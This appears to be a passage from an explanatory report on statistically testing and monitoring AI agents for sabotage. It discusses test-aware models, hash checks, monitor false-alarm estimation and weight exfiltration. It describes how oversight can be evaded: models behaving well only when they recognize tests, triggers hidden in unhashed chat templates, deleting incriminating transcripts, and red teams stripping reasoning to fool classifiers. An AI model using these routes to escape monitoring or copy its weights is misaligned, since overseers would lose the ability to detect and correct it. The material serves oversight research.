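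Both judges graded the quality of the answers, and most answers from the altered systems were good. When the researchers asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering instead, it flagged 54.0% of the original systems' outputs and 52.6% of those from systems with an altered prompt, so a flag was not evidence of tampering.

### Models that can recognize a test

Being tested can itself change how a model behaves. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) warns that models that behave alike in tests may behave differently in use if anything about the tests reveals that they are tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that passing a test therefore shows only that a model behaves well under that test's conditions.

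Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. The test layouts always have guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when there are no guardrails.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

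Even 100,000 test runs of each agent revealed no difference between them. Santos-Grueiro built the second agent to behave this way, so the simulation shows that such an agent is possible but gives no evidence that one is likely.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to output the label "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. With the original wording, the model chose the correct label for every new request. With 1,440 reworded evaluation prompts, it never output "comply", but in 982 cases it produced neither label. Those malformed outputs would have alerted a tester, so rewording the cues in a test can be useful even when it doesn't expose the hidden behavior.

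A more thorough solution is to make tests resemble real work. The agent can behave differently in tests only if it sees something different, and the data processing inequality says that its behavior can differ no more than what it sees. Suppose half of a set of tasks are tests, and the best possible guesser, shown everything the agent sees, could correctly label 55% of the tasks as tests or real work. The total variation distance between what the agent sees in tests and in real work is then 0.10, so its misbehavior rate can be at most 10 percentage points higher in real work than in tests.

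That is still a weak guarantee. To bring the limit down to 0.1 points, the best guesser would have to be right no more than 50.05% of the time. Telling 50.05% apart from 50% takes about 6 million guesses. A poor result from one guesser also doesn't rule out a better guesser.

### Checking the system instead of its outputs

If the outputs lack evidence of misbehavior, the overseer can examine the model's internals. Two models can give the same answer through different internal computations, so Santos-Grueiro suggests also recording internal activations, without claiming that current tools can give guarantees. Probes might detect a harmful instruction in the system prompt on any task, because the model processes the instruction every time. A model that learned its trigger in training may give probes much less to detect until the trigger appears.

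Some hidden behavior never appears in a model's current outputs, whatever the input. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs on every input and still behave differently after an update, even a harmless one. Unlimited testing before the update can't tell them apart, so the overseer has to test again after every update.

An overseer worried about tampering can also check whether the deployed system is the one that passed the tests. Su and colleagues computed a hash (a short code that changes when its input changes) for each component. By comparing the hashes, they detected all six kinds of tampering and the harmful instruction with a trigger, without reading any outputs.

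This check has gaps too. A harmless rewording of the system prompt also changed its hash, so someone has to review each mismatch. When the researchers put the harmful instruction in the chat template, which they had not hashed, every hash matched, but 86% of outputs on triggered inputs were harmful. Matching hashes also can't show that the tested model was safe, because any hidden trigger it already had would also be in the deployed copy.

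The transcripts need the same protection. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* analyzes data from which some samples may be missing. If a share c of transcripts can go missing and TV is at most c, the remaining transcripts can look the same whether or not the model misbehaves. An agent that sabotages 1 episode in 1,000 can therefore escape every test on its transcripts if it can delete the incriminating 0.1%. This is why the audit-log bug, which removes the agent's commands from the record, is dangerous.

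### Too few innocent transcripts

The figure of 80,000 transcripts applies when the overseer knows the monitor's false alarm rate exactly. In practice, the overseer estimates that rate from a limited number, m, of innocent transcripts, and more live traffic does not reduce the error in the estimate.

If a test would need M live transcripts with a known false alarm rate, it needs n live transcripts with an estimated one, where

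1/n + 1/m = 1/M, or n = Mm/(m − M)

With M = 80,000, this gives:

| Innocent transcripts (m) | Live transcripts needed (n) |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 87,000 |
| 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 81,000 | 6,480,000 |
| 80,000 or fewer | No number is enough |

With only 40,000 innocent transcripts, power levels off at about 55%, even with unlimited live traffic.

In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) found the same ceiling when testing whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. They had 250 clean questions for comparison and five ways of scoring a model's responses. To detect that a model had seen 20% of a benchmark, the best score had an M of 69 and needed 96 benchmark questions. Another had an M of 193 and needed 837. For the two weakest scores, M was above 250, so no benchmark would have been large enough.

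The formula is an approximation that can fail badly in small samples. In all nine experiments that passed the researchers' validity check, a similar formula gave sample sizes with less than the intended 80% power, ranging from 1% to 74%. Simulating the actual test worked better, giving sample sizes with 79% to 92% power in eight of the experiments and correctly giving none in the ninth. The approximation is safer in the 80,000-transcript example, where the overseer expects about 800 false alarms, than in a test where only a few are expected.

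The best solution is usually a better monitor, because it lowers M. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces M to about 10,000. With 100,000 innocent transcripts, the test then needs about 11,000 live transcripts instead of 400,000. The overseer can also produce more innocent transcripts by running a trusted model.

Examples of misbehavior can also reduce the amount of live data needed. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) studied how simulated samples from both hypotheses can make up for a shortage of real data, and *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2026) covers cases where one hypothesis has more simulated samples than the other. Suppose transcripts fall into 100 million categories and the two hypotheses are far apart. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a test with 100 million innocent samples and a million guilty ones needs about 100 live samples,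 while a test without the guilty samples needs about 10,000. The guilty samples must show the same misbehavior as the live model, and samples from model organisms might not.

More innocent transcripts don't help if they come from a different kind of work. Suppose the false alarm rate varies between 0.95% and 1.05% as users' tasks change. A model that sabotages 1 episode in 1,000 and an innocent model could then both have a flag rate of 1.04%, and counting flags in more transcripts wouldn't distinguish them.

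Underestimating this kind of uncertainty can make a test useless. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* gives examples in which a test allows for slightly too little contamination of the data and, as the sample grows, its two error rates add up to nearly 1, which is no better than guessing. Running a trusted model on the same tasks is again the best protection.

### A single decisive act

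Pooling works because a model that misbehaves repeatedly leaves repeated evidence. If an agent does one harmful thing only once, such as copying its weights to an outside server, only one transcript will contain misbehavior. The power of any test is then the monitor's recall on that transcript, and even a million earlier transcripts can't raise it.

Those earlier transcripts are also weak evidence that the act won't happen. If a million episodes don't contain the act, the upper limit on its rate is about 3 in a million at 95% confidence. At that rate, there is still a 95% chance that it will happen at least once in the next million episodes. The limit also assumes that the agent misbehaves at random. If the agent is waiting for an opportunity that hasn't come up yet, its past behavior is almost no evidence of what it will do when one does.

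Testers can run many trials of a single act by staging the opportunity for it repeatedly in a sandbox. If the agent takes the opportunity 5% of the time and can't tell that the trials are staged, testers have a 95% chance of catching it at least once in 59 trials.

In deployment, the best response is to limit the harm a single action can do. Suppose a monitor with 50% recall checks each transfer before it leaves. An agent that can copy its weights out in one transfer will get past the monitor half the time. If a cap on transfer size forces it to use ten transfers, and the monitor's misses are independent, all ten will get through only about 0.1% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because a monitor that misses one transfer is more likely to miss similar ones, but a slower copy also gives people time to respond.

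Limiting the damage helps even when detection fails. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts, cutting the damage from each miss tenfold reduces the expected loss as much as catching 98% would. An overseer might keep backups that the agent can't delete, or require a person to approve any irreversible action.

### When reviewers can't agree on intent

Recall and precision both depend on labels, and reviewers often can't tell whether misbehavior was intentional. In 2025, researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet score about 3,000 transcripts for intentional violations of a model's guidelines. They then read 25 of the highest-scoring transcripts and judged 6 to be real violations, 5 to be false alarms and 14 to be ambiguous.

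The classifier's precision was therefore between 24% and 80%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous transcripts. With 100 times as many transcripts, the sampling error would shrink tenfold, but this range would stay the same if the proportions held. The 14 ambiguous transcripts were nearly 0.5% of the whole collection, about five times the number expected to contain sabotage at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The collection mixed public and synthetic transcripts, so the share of ambiguous transcripts in live traffic could be quite different.

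Testing a classifier against a red team that tries to fool it makes the labeling problem worse. Suppose an agent writes code that sends users' input to a database without removing hidden commands. If its written reasoning describes this as a chance to escape, reviewers will agree that it is sabotage. The red team would start by removing that reasoning, and the remaining code could equally be a careless mistake. The classifier then fails mostly on transcripts that people can't label either, so nobody can count its misses.

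One way to get reliable labels is to count only the transcripts that a panel of experts labels unanimously, but this works only for blatant misbehavior. Another is to label consequences instead of intent. Testers can check whether database code was unsafe, and a monitor that blocks unsafe code prevents the harm whether the agent was malicious or careless.

When the overseer needs to know about intent, varying the circumstances, as with the audit-log repairs, is more useful than further labeling. The overseer could offer the agent two database functions, only one of which is safe, and randomly change which one that is between runs. An agent that doesn't check will pick the unsafe function about half the time, while an agent that wants the security hole will pick it more often. Ten unsafe picks in ten runs are 1,024 times as likely from an agent that always picks the unsafe function as from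 one that doesn't check. A weaker preference takes more runs to detect, but nobody has to judge the agent's motives from a single transcript.
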